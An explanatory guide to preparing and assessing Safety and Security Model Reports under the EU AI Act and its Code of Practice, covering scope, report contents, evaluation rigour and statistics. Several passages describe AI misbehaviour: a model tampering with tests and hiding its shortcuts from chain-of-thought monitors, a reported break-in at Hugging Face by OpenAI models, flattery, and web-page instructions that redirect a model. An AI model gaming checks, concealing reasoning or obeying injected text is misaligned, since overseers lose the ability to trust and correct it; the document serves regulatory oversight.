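# Safety and Security Model Reports: preparing and assessing the evidence on a general-purpose AI model's risks

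## What a Model Report is and who must prepare one

A Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report) is a document in which the developer of a highly capable general-purpose AI model explains to a regulator what the model can do, how the developer tested it, what protects against harm, and why the remaining risk is acceptable. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. The regulator is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models under the European Union's AI Act. The name and the list of contents come from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary set of commitments from July 2025 that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act.

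The report lets the AI Office check a developer's safety decision without repeating all the work behind it. Testing a leading model for dangerous abilities takes specialist staff, a lot of computing power and access to internal versions of the model, so no regulator could repeat it for every release. Suppose the developer of a hypothetical Model A has concluded that the risk of the model helping with cyber-attacks is acceptable. In its Model Report, the developer must describe the hacking tests, how it scored them and how it tried to draw out the model's full ability. It must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues write in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* that the samples are meant "to facilitate independent interpretation of the model evaluation results". An official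 who doubts the conclusion can then look for a weak step, such as a test that was too easy or a safeguard that nobody seriously attacked.

### Which models and which companies

The duties behind the report apply only to models with *systemic risk*. Article 3(65) of the AI Act sets three conditions for such a risk. It must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, through the companies that build on the model to their customers.

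The law uses training compute as a proxy for "high-impact" capabilities because nobody can measure them directly. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, consolidated to July 2026, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers), unless its provider shows otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. If Model A's training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, it qualifies on compute alone.

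The threshold matches the definition only loosely, because 10^25 is a fixed number while the definition depends on the most advanced models, which keep changing. The European Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, but the July 2026 text still has the original figure. Under the Commission's guidance on the scope of these rules, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue in the notification that the model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra obligations stop applying on the day it informs the developer. If it rejects the argument, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

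The obligations fall on the *provider*, the company or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based. The Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, but not if their model carries systemic risk. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. For Model A, that is more than 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

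Models that never leave the company are a harder case. The Commission's guidance treats a model as placed on the market if the provider uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns that companies cannot assume their in-house models are out of scope. The paper's opening example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. The guidance is not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act, so it will probably remain unclear for some time exactly which in-house models are covered.

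### From Article 55 to the Code

Article 55 of the Act contains the duties themselves, and it is short. In the Future of Life Institute's online text of *Article 55*, providers of models with systemic risk have to do four things:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model or its safeguards fail), and document that testing;
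- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyber-attack.

The article does not use the term "Model Report", and it does not specify what counts as a good evaluation or how much risk is too much. The Act leaves that detail to codes of practice, which providers may rely on until a harmonised European standard exists.

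The Commission appointed independent experts to write the Code, and the chairs of its Safety and Security chapter say in a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute that drafting took nine months. The drafters could build on earlier documents. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed "model cards", short sheets that record a model's intended uses and its measured performance for different groups of people. By 2023 developers such as OpenAI were issuing longer "system cards" with major releases, which also covered safety tests and safeguards. Both kinds of card were voluntary, and each company chose what to include. The Code's drafters moved towards prescribing the contents. Their third draft, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), came out in March 2025, after each earlier round had drawn hundreds of written submissions.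 The chairs had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead of including key performance indicators, and they warned readers not to expect any indicators in the final text.

The Code sets no pass marks, so each provider has to set its own criteria for acceptable risk and justify them in its Model Report, and the AI Office has to judge the justification. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and communicate biological risk, which makes their evaluations hard to compare. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects more broadly that the Office, which has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, works with definitions that the providers themselves partly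 set. Fixed indicators would have made comparison easier, but they would have become outdated quickly, and the chairs listed the ability to update rapidly among their drafting principles.

The final Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments for providers of systemic-risk models, down from sixteen in the March draft. Most of them spell out one of the four duties in Article 55. Under Commitment 1, a provider adopts a Safety and Security Framework, its company-wide rules for assessing and accepting risk. Under Commitments 2, 3 and 4, it identifies the systemic risks of a particular model, analyses them (the step that includes evaluations), and decides whether they are acceptable. Commitment 5 covers safety mitigations such as filters and refusal training, and Commitment 6 covers protecting the model from theft. If the risk is not acceptable, the provider adds mitigations and repeats the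 assessment before it proceeds. Commitment 7 is the Model Report, in which the provider documents all of this for the AI Office. The last three commitments cover responsibilities inside the company, serious incidents, and record-keeping together with public summaries.

### Signing and not signing

Signing the Code simplifies a provider's relationship with the regulator. In its questions and answers for prospective signatories, the European Commission commits to focusing its enforcement on monitoring adherence to the Code when providers adhere to it. It also expects to trust these providers more because they are open about their measures.

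Under the chapter's objectives, however, adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" that a provider has met its obligations, so the Commission could in principle find that a company had breached Article 55 even if it had followed every measure. A provider that opts out of one chapter loses the benefit of signing for the matters that chapter covers. Signatories can withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign the new version when the text changes.

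A company that does not sign the Code must still meet every obligation in Article 55. It has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, report its measures to the AI Office, and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the company's measures with those in the Code. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Office will know less about what they do. GovAI adds that the Code informs the Commission's assessment of these alternative approaches. The Code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that rejected it, and a thorough gap analysis against Commitment 7 would probably contain most of what a Model Report contains.

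On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, infers that the Office expects providers either to have signed the Code by now or to comply with its three chapters some other way. Providers of systemic-risk models also got questions about Article 55.

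As of September 2026, the European Commission's official page on the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 21 signatories. They include the American companies Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the European developers Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. The other thirteen are AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI has also signed, but only the Safety and Security chapter. It is therefore in the same position as the others on Model Reports, but has to show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

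The list has changed since April 2026, when the European Commission's page had 28 names besides xAI. Eight of those are no longer on it. Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are on neither version. The length of the list is a poor guide to how many Model Reports the AI Office receives, because the Commission describes the Safety and Security chapter as relevant only to the "small number" of providers with the most advanced models. Other companies can choose to sign it.

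### The report and its neighbours

Signatories can build on work they already do. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports, for instance, that in July 2026 OpenAI set out how its existing safety, security and transparency work lines up with the Code. Because the paperwork overlaps so much, the Model Report is easy to confuse with three other documents: the Framework, the system card, and the Model Documentation Form, a template from the Code's Transparency chapter.

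| Document | Author | Main readers | Subject | Timing | Public or confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Report | Signatory with a systemic-risk model | AI Office | One model's risks, tests and mitigations, and the reasons for proceeding | Before the model goes on the EU market, then updates | Confidential; public summary where necessary |
| Framework | The same signatory | AI Office | Company-wide rules for assessing and accepting risk | Before the model goes on the market, with a review at least yearly | Confidential; public summary where necessary |
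| Model Documentation Form | Signatory with any general-purpose model, apart from some open-source ones | AI Office, national authorities, companies building on the model | Technical facts: design, licence, training data, compute, energy | Before the model goes on the market, then kept current | Shared with those readers; publication optional |
| System card | Developer | The public | Selected tests and safeguards | Usually at release | Public |

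The Framework and the Model Report depend most closely on each other. A provider might say in its Framework that a model able to carry out a certain kind of cyber-attack unaided belongs in a higher risk tier and needs stronger safeguards. It must then show in the Model Report which tier Model A has reached and that the matching safeguards are in place. An official who read the report without the Framework would see which tier the provider had assigned, but not the rule it had applied.

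The Model Documentation Form has a different legal basis, *Article 53* (as published by the European Commission), which covers all general-purpose models, whether or not they carry systemic risk. According to the note at the head of the Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, companies that build on the model should receive their share of the information without having to ask, whereas the AI Office and national authorities get theirs only when the Office requests it. Using the form is optional, and signatories "may choose" it to supply the required minimum, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*.

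The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* places the documentation of a systemic-risk model's safety evaluations under Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security chapter, not in the form. Under that measure, the provider keeps additional records for at least ten years after release, with detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations. The AI Office can ask for these records when the Model Report leaves a question unanswered.

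System cards, the documents most outsiders know, cover much of the same material as Model Reports. Developers decide what goes into a system card and can leave out embarrassing or commercially sensitive results, but a Model Report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. The AI Office must receive the report without redactions unless national security law requires them. Article 55 places the information, including trade secrets, under the Act's confidentiality rules. The Code does not prevent a provider from publishing the whole report, and a public link is one of the permitted ways to deliver it.

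### What goes into it

The contents fall into five blocks, one for each of Measures 7.1 to 7.5 in the Code.

| Measure | Block | What the provider supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | Model description and behaviour | What the model is, how the provider built it, its versions and uses, and how the provider intends it to behave |
| 7.2 | Reasons for proceeding | Why the risks are acceptable, with what safety margin, what would overturn that judgement, and how the provider made the decision |
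| 7.3 | Risk identification, analysis and mitigation | Risk estimates, evaluation results with samples, safety and security mitigations, and development plans for the next six months |
| 7.4 | External reports | Available reports by independent evaluators and security reviewers, or a justification for using no outside evaluator |
| 7.5 | Changes to the risk landscape | Developments with wider consequences, such as a new training technique or reasoning that humans find harder to read |

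Measure 7.3 will take up most of the pages, but Measure 7.2 contains the decision that the AI Office has to assess, and the other blocks largely support it. Measure 7.5 differs from the others because it covers what can be learned from the model about where the technology is heading, which may also affect how other companies' models need to be tested. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail throughout, to the extent that their size and capacity make this necessary.

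Providers have some freedom in deciding which risks to analyse, but not for the four *specified systemic risks* in the Code's first appendix. Every provider has to treat these as systemic risks of its model:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk: the model enables attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials, for example by significantly lowering the barriers for someone who wants to make them.
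- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include goals that differ from what humans intended, deception, self-replication, and models that create or improve other models on their own.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure, for instance by finding vulnerabilities and writing the code to exploit them automatically.
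- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

Beyond these four specified risks, the provider must search for other systemic risks, starting from broad types such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. It may use another test of acceptability for a risk it finds itself if measurable tiers do not suit that risk, but it must define tiers for each of the four. Those tiers must be based on what the model can do and include at least one that the model has not reached. They are easier to define for cyber offence, where a tester can count the systems a model breaks into, than for manipulation or loss of control. Model A's developer must define them for all four risks, even if it believes that only the cyber risk is close to unacceptable.

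## Deciding what the report covers and describing the model

A provider has to decide what counts as "the model" before describing it. Companies usually run several versions of one model at once, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. In the glossary of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, Samwald and colleagues treat all the versions that together make up the systemic risk as one model. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use.

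### Which versions and models to include

Suppose Model A exists in three versions. The public chat version refuses to write attack code, and filters check its inputs and outputs. A version for vetted security companies has no restrictions on hacking. The developer's own testers use a "helpful-only" version, which has no refusal training. The report has to cover all three, including the helpful-only version, which no customer will use.

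The helpful-only version matters because safeguards can fail. Someone who tricks the chat version into ignoring its refusal training, or who steals the parameters and trains the refusals away, gets something close to the helpful-only version. The provider must therefore compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, meaning the model performing at its full ability. It must also describe the versions that are or will be on the market or in use, and how their safeguards and risks differ. "Use" includes the provider's own use, so the description also covers versions that only the company's engineers work with. An old version with few remaining users probably needs only a line or two, since it adds little to the total risk.

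One report may cover several models only if the risk assessment and safeguards for one model cannot be understood without reference to the others. Suppose Model A's developer also sells Model A Mini, a smaller model, and uses Model A to screen Mini's answers for attack code. Nobody could judge Mini's safeguards without knowing how well Model A screens its answers, so a joint report is reasonable. Launching two models on the same day would not be reason enough. Separate reports can still share material, because a provider may refer to information that the AI Office already has.

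### The lighter route

Some models qualify for reduced duties because they are no more dangerous than a model the provider has already assessed. Campos (2025), who founded the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, explains the purpose in *The EU Code of Practice* using Anthropic's model family. If Anthropic trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together and shows that Opus is safe, it should have little extra to do for Sonnet and Haiku, as long as they have similar safeguards.

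The comparison is between two single versions, and the provider makes it separately for each systemic risk. Mini might qualify for biological risk and fail for cyber risk. The model on the other side of the comparison has to be a *safe reference model*, which must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
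- The provider knows enough about its architecture, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the provider's own models. It also assumes it for another company's model if the provider has everything it would need to do the full assessment itself, including the parameters.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then counts as *similarly safe or safer* if it passes these tests:

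- The provider foresees no materially different way for the risk to come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant light-weight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk.
- No known difference between the models, for instance in architecture or safeguards, could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and nothing else suggests that it has risen.

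The provider must allow a safety margin for measurement error and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model, and must justify in the Model Report how the two models meet the conditions. The benchmark test is the easiest to check but the weakest, because light-weight benchmarks are quick tests. Mini could match Model A's score and still be more dangerous if its refusal training were easier to remove, which only the last test would detect.

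Under the first condition for reference models, a model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment. This gap matters less over time, because the new model must not be materially more capable than its reference. A model from early 2025, for example, cannot serve as a reference for a leading model of late 2026.

The status removes four duties:

| Duty | Ordinary model | Similarly safe or safer model |
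|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent external evaluators before release | Required, unless the provider searches and finds nobody qualified | Not required |
| Free access for external evaluators after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Required | Not required |
| Report update at least every six months | Required for the provider's most capable models, with some exceptions | Not required if the status holds for every identified risk |
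| Public summary of the Model Report | Required where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Not required |

This reduces the provider's work less than Campos's account suggests. The provider still has to file a Model Report for Mini, put appropriate safeguards in place and decide that the risk is acceptable. Much of the reduction probably comes from a separate principle in the chapter's recitals, under which providers need not repeat earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

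If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months either to find another reference for the models that relied on it or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. Suppose users discover that Model A can carry out attacks that its developer had ruled out, and this gives reasonable grounds to think its risk is unacceptable. Mini then loses its status too, even if nobody has found anything wrong with Mini. During the six months, the provider may still proceed only while the risk is acceptable.

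The allowance for minor increases creates a loophole if providers can compare each new model with the one before it. Suppose Model A solves 60 of 100 tasks on a light-weight cyber benchmark and has had a full assessment. Its successor solves 62, and the provider disregards the difference as minor. If that successor can serve as a reference, the next model may solve 64. After five such rounds, the provider has a model that solves 70 tasks, and no outside evaluator has had to test any model since the first.

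The Code does not settle whether a model that took the lighter route can become a reference. The stricter reading, that it cannot, is more convincing. The rule on lost status refers to "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, which implies that a model on the lighter route has not completed it. This reading also fits the chapter's instruction to interpret every measure in light of its purpose. A provider could still argue that its model completed the full assessment, because the Code waives outside evaluation for such models. Under the stricter reading, the developer would have to compare each successor with Model A itself, and an increase from 60 to 70 is hard to call minor.

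A provider can remove the doubt by writing the stricter rule into its Framework. Such a rule would fit in the section on similarly safe or safer models in the example Framework from METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models.

### Describing the model and its uses

Measure 7.1 starts with a high-level description of the model's architecture, training method, training data and capabilities. The description also covers the model's *propensities* (how it tends to behave) and *affordances* (what its set-up allows it to do, such as running code or browsing the web). The provider must explain how the model differs in these respects from its other models on the market. Those differences are probably the most useful part for an official who has read the previous model's report, because they show where old test results may no longer apply.

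The provider must also describe how people have used the model and how it expects them to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. If Model A's developer uses it to write and score the hacking tests for its successor, any blind spot in Model A weakens the evidence about the successor. An official who did not know about this use might take the two models' reports for independent evidence.

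Heavy use of a model in research could also speed up the arrival of more dangerous models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but it also finds that some components of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. The natural follow-up question for the AI Office is whether safety testing is one of those components.

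### Specifying intended behaviour

The rest of Measure 7.1 concerns how the provider wants the model to behave. The provider has to state the principles the model should follow, how it should rank principles and instructions, and the topics on which it should refuse. The provider must also supply the system prompt, which contains the instructions and background information the model receives before a user's first message. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish long documents on how their models should behave, called the Model Spec and Claude's Constitution.

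The Code does not set a level of detail for the model specification. In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a GovAI policy brief, Chan (2026) derives one from the requirement's likely purpose, which is to help the AI Office judge whether the safeguards suit the risks. A specification can help because it is often part of the safeguards. Some developers train their models on the principles in the specification and use it as a baseline for spotting bad behaviour. OpenAI, for instance, withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model flattered users in ways that conflicted with its intended behaviour.

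On this reading, a specification needs every detail that could significantly affect systemic risk, but it can still be short. For example, a rule against giving any information on building chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, "even general factual information", is short and clear. A rule against helping people obtain such weapons leaves it unclear whether the model may explain in general terms how they work. Such explanations have educational value and can help defenders, but they might also help an attacker, so the AI Office needs to know which ones the provider allows. Similarly, "do not assist with cyber-attacks" would be too vague for Model A, because it leaves it unclear whether the model may explain a published vulnerability or write a working exploit for a company testing its own network. The version for vetted security companies presumably may do both, so the specification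 has to cover the versions separately.

Principles can also conflict with each other, but listing every conflict would be unmanageable. OpenAI's Model Spec has more than 30 principles, and even 30 form 435 pairs. (Chan's figure of more than 800 seems to count each pair twice.) Chan therefore limits the duty to conflicts that could significantly affect systemic risk. For example, honesty can conflict with withholding dangerous information. A user's instructions can also conflict with instructions hidden in a web page that the model reads, which could direct the model to manipulate the user. A provider can also meet the requirement with a general ranking of all principles and instructions, as OpenAI does.

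A provider might leave something out by mistake or carelessness. An earlier version of Claude's Constitution, for example, had no principles on how independently the model should act, which matters for loss of control. Chan suggests the AI Office look elsewhere for signs of unstated intentions. If a company advertises that its model can work on its own for hours, it presumably has views on how far that independence should go. If it tests for flattery, it presumably does not want its model to flatter. The AI Office could then ask whether the omission was deliberate.

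The Code's phrase "the system prompt" is ambiguous because one model can run with many prompts. Chan argues that a provider must supply the prompts for all of its own products that use the model, but not other companies' prompts, which it cannot foresee. The chat prompt for xAI's Grok 4 had an instruction on handling loaded political questions that the prompt for outside developers lacked. An official who saw only the developers' prompt would have missed a possible safeguard against manipulation. The singular wording counts somewhat against Chan's reading, but this matters little because the AI Office could probably request the other prompts under Measure 10.1 anyway.

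When Chan wrote in March 2026, xAI published its prompts and Anthropic published those for its web and mobile apps, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind had not provided theirs. Keeping the prompts accurate is harder than supplying them once, because companies revise them routinely and staff sometimes change them without permission. Chan recommends that the AI Office ask whether the prompts are current, compare them with prompts that outsiders have extracted, and request records of how the company prevents unauthorised changes. The Code accepts hyperlinks for the specification, so a link to a page with dated versions would probably work better than a copy in the report.

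### Plans and wider changes

Under point 4 of Measure 7.3, the provider outlines its plans for the next six months. It describes the techniques and resources, including other AI models, that it intends to use to develop the model further. It also explains how future models may differ in what they can do and tend to do, and which new safeguards it intends to add. The plans do not bind the provider, because the Code treats information about future developments as subject to change.

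The AI Office can compare these plans with the provider's Framework, in which the provider estimates when it will have a model above the highest risk tier it has reached so far. If Model A's developer estimates that this is eighteen months away for cyber risk, but plans to spend the next six months training its models intensively on hacking tasks, an official would have good reason to ask how the estimate accounts for that training.

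The Code's examples of wider changes under Measure 7.5 include new ways of improving capabilities, much more efficient architectures, and techniques that make it easier to spread training over many sites. Another example is a model whose *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, has become harder for humans to read.

Readable reasoning matters because developers use it to catch misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) calls it a promising but imperfect safety tool that may be fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs who drafted the Code, is a co-author.

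Google has since published an example of how training can damage this tool. It analysed an existing run in which the training process could see the model's written reasoning and put direct pressure on it. The model sometimes took shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without doing the task properly, such as tampering with the test that a program has to pass. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's report. Over the run, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its shortcuts could therefore have caught at most about 89% of them at the start and 64% at the end.

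In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is some evidence that this pressure was the cause. But the run was small and did not contribute to any product, so its figures are weak evidence of the size of the effect in Gemini 4 Argon. Earlier research on the wider question is also mixed, according to *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, a forum post on reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty).

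A regulator needs to know about such training because its effects can look like progress. An official who saw only that the model mentioned shortcuts less often would conclude that it had become more honest, when it was hiding more. Such training would also weaken any argument for acceptable risk that depends on monitoring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases, and the company has so far based monitorability partly on written reasoning. Other providers may have the same problem, since another forum post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, accuses Anthropic of the same kind of training. If one provider reports the problem, the AI Office can ask the others whether they have checked for it.

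It is less clear that Measure 7.5 would have obliged Google to report this run. The measure covers changes that result from developing, selling or using "the model", and the run was not part of any production model, so Google could have left it out on a narrow reading. A broader reading would include the run because it bears on how well a safeguard works, which is one of the Code's own examples.

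A released model that shows less of its reasoning is a simpler case. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, September 2026) reported that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. Model Reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot check what OpenAI told the AI Office about Astra.

Two months later OpenAI published a study of two rough indicators of the problem. One is how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, which improves with better basic training and some changes in architecture. The other is how much a model can control what it writes in its reasoning, which can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text from other models. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

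Providers may not have such measurements when they file. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its written reasoning better than any other current model, but that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark did not yet exist. Google could only have told the AI Office in a later update.

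## Turning evaluation and red-team results into evidence

Under Measure 7.3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a provider has to describe each test as well as its result. If a model solves 42 of 100 hacking tasks, an official cannot interpret that number without knowing how hard the tasks were, which tools the model had and whether it refused any of the tasks.

### What to report for each test

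The description covers how the provider ran the test, the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation (the work of drawing out the model's full ability). The provider also compares the scores with human performance, where that makes sense, and across model versions and test settings. For Model A's main cyber test, which is much harder than the light-weight benchmark mentioned earlier, the entries might look like this:

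| Item | Model A's main cyber test |
|---|---|
| Method | Helpful-only version, one attempt per task, four-hour limit, isolated network |
| Tasks | 100 simulated company systems, each with a flaw that the model has to find and exploit |
| Scoring | Success means retrieving a secret file; a program checks this automatically |
| Elicitation | Standard hacking tools, software for keeping notes and retrying commands, fine-tuning on similar tasks |
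| Human baseline | Security professionals with the same tools and a day per task solved 18 of a random 30 |
| Other versions | Version for security companies: 41 solved. Chat version: 6 solved, 80 refused |
| Other settings | 31 solved without the hacking tools |

Comparing versions matters because companies often test a version that most customers never get. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, for instance, reports the cyber results for GPT-6 Astra under a form of access called Daybreak Blue, not the default configuration. An official who missed this could misjudge what an ordinary user can do with the model.

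Refusals also distort scores. Model A's chat version solved only 6 tasks, but it refused 80, so its score mostly measures its refusal training. OpenAI handles this by counting refusals as successes, which gives "a conservative upper bound" on performance. A forum post, *GPT-6 Astra the system card, alignment and what comes next*, quotes this rule and argues that the few large increases in Astra's biology scores probably came from the adjustment. For Model A's chat version, the rule would give 86%, which is too high to be useful. Testing the helpful-only version mostly avoids the problem. A provider that adjusts for refusals should also report the raw score and the number of refusals.

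Published reports sometimes lack much more basic facts. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy criticise the GPT-6 Astra system card for giving "barely any details" about a test for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The card omits even the number of test items. Reuel was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code.

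The same article raises the question of whether OpenAI re-ran tests under different conditions to get better scores. For a dangerous capability, the highest score is the cautious one to report because it comes closest to what the model can do, but picking the best of several runs on a safety test would hide failures. A provider can avoid this suspicion by reporting every run.

The random samples that accompany each test can be *trajectories*, the step-by-step records of what a model did. The provider must also include any trajectory that materially affects the understanding of a risk, even if the random selection missed it. For example, during one of OpenAI's cyber tests, Astra found two vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maintainers and used them in an attack. The records of such runs would belong in a Model Report even if there were only two among thousands.

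### The quality standard

Appendix 3 of the Code requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which consists of internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The standard applies to the full assessment before release, but not to the lighter checks that a provider runs during development.

A test has *internal validity* if its result is as accurate as possible in the test setting and free of errors in method. The Code's suggestions include using large samples, re-running the test with different prompts, reading the transcripts and keeping test data out of training. In OpenAI's cyber tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write working attacks for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI was concerned about *contamination*, meaning that the test material might have been in the model's training data. It therefore built a second test from 20 more recently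 disclosed, serious vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra still did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that it was not just reproducing answers from its training data.

Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, propose a stricter rule for contaminated tests. Once their contamination measure reaches 0.40, the evaluator treats the benchmark result as void and marks the quality being tested as "not applicable" rather than zero. They have not yet tested the framework in practice, but the distinction is useful for a Model Report because readers can easily mistake a missing measurement for a low score.

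*External validity* means that the result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A provider can show this by documenting the test environment and how it differs from the real world. The simulated companies in Model A's test have no security staff watching for intruders, so the score may overstate the danger. Real attackers can also take weeks, while the test allows only four hours, which may make the score too low. An official needs to know about both differences, and preferably which one the provider thinks has the larger effect.

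*Reproducibility* means that other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. A provider can demonstrate it through an independent reproduction, or by securely giving the AI Office the test data and code. Results can depend on small technical choices. In a multiple-choice test, for example, an evaluator can read the probability that the model assigns to each answer or have the model write out its answer. As Raza and colleagues point out, the same model can score differently under the two methods, and written answers also depend on settings such as the amount of randomness. The provider should therefore record the method and the settings.

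Elicitation must be at least state of the art, and the Code adds two minimum conditions. Testers must be as skilled at elicitation as the misusers in the provider's own risk scenarios. They must also test the model the way people are likely to use it, including its tools and the software around it. If one of Model A's scenarios involves a criminal group that can fine-tune a stolen copy, testers who only try different prompts have not done enough. Under the first condition, however, a provider that imagines only amateur attackers can justify a weaker test, so an official should probably read the risk scenarios before the test results.

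The standard also requires an internal testing team to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Suitable qualifications include a PhD, three years of relevant work or having developed a widely used evaluation method. The team needs access to the model version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to the model's written reasoning and internal states. It also needs information such as earlier results and relevant training data, which helps it check for contamination. Under the Code, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and methods. Outside testers must get comparable access and time.

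The provider has to describe this access and these resources in the Model Report. They affect how strongly a low score indicates limited ability. If Model A's testers had received the final version five days before launch, an official could treat 42 solved tasks as a minimum but not as an estimate of the model's full ability.

### Sampling error, zero results and small samples

Even a well-run test uses only a sample of the possible tasks, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. Suppose Model A's developer has set a risk tier at a 50% success rate on this kind of task. Model A's score of 42% on 100 tasks is below the tier, but the standard error, which measures the variation between samples, is √(0.42 × 0.58 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a rough 95% interval of 32% to 52%. The Wilson method, usually more accurate,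 gives 33% to 52%. Both intervals include 50%, so the test does not rule out that Model A has reached the tier.

More tasks would narrow the interval. If the model had solved 84 of 200, the score would still be 42%, but the interval would be about 35% to 49%, which excludes the 50% tier. A repeat test could score differently, though. If the model's true rate is 42%, a new 200-task test would exclude 50% only about three times in five, and the provider would need about 300 tasks to raise that chance to 80%. This chance is the test's *statistical power*, which the Code lists among the ways to show internal validity. OpenAI's V8 test had only 20 items, and a score of 50% on 20 items has an interval of 30% to 70%.

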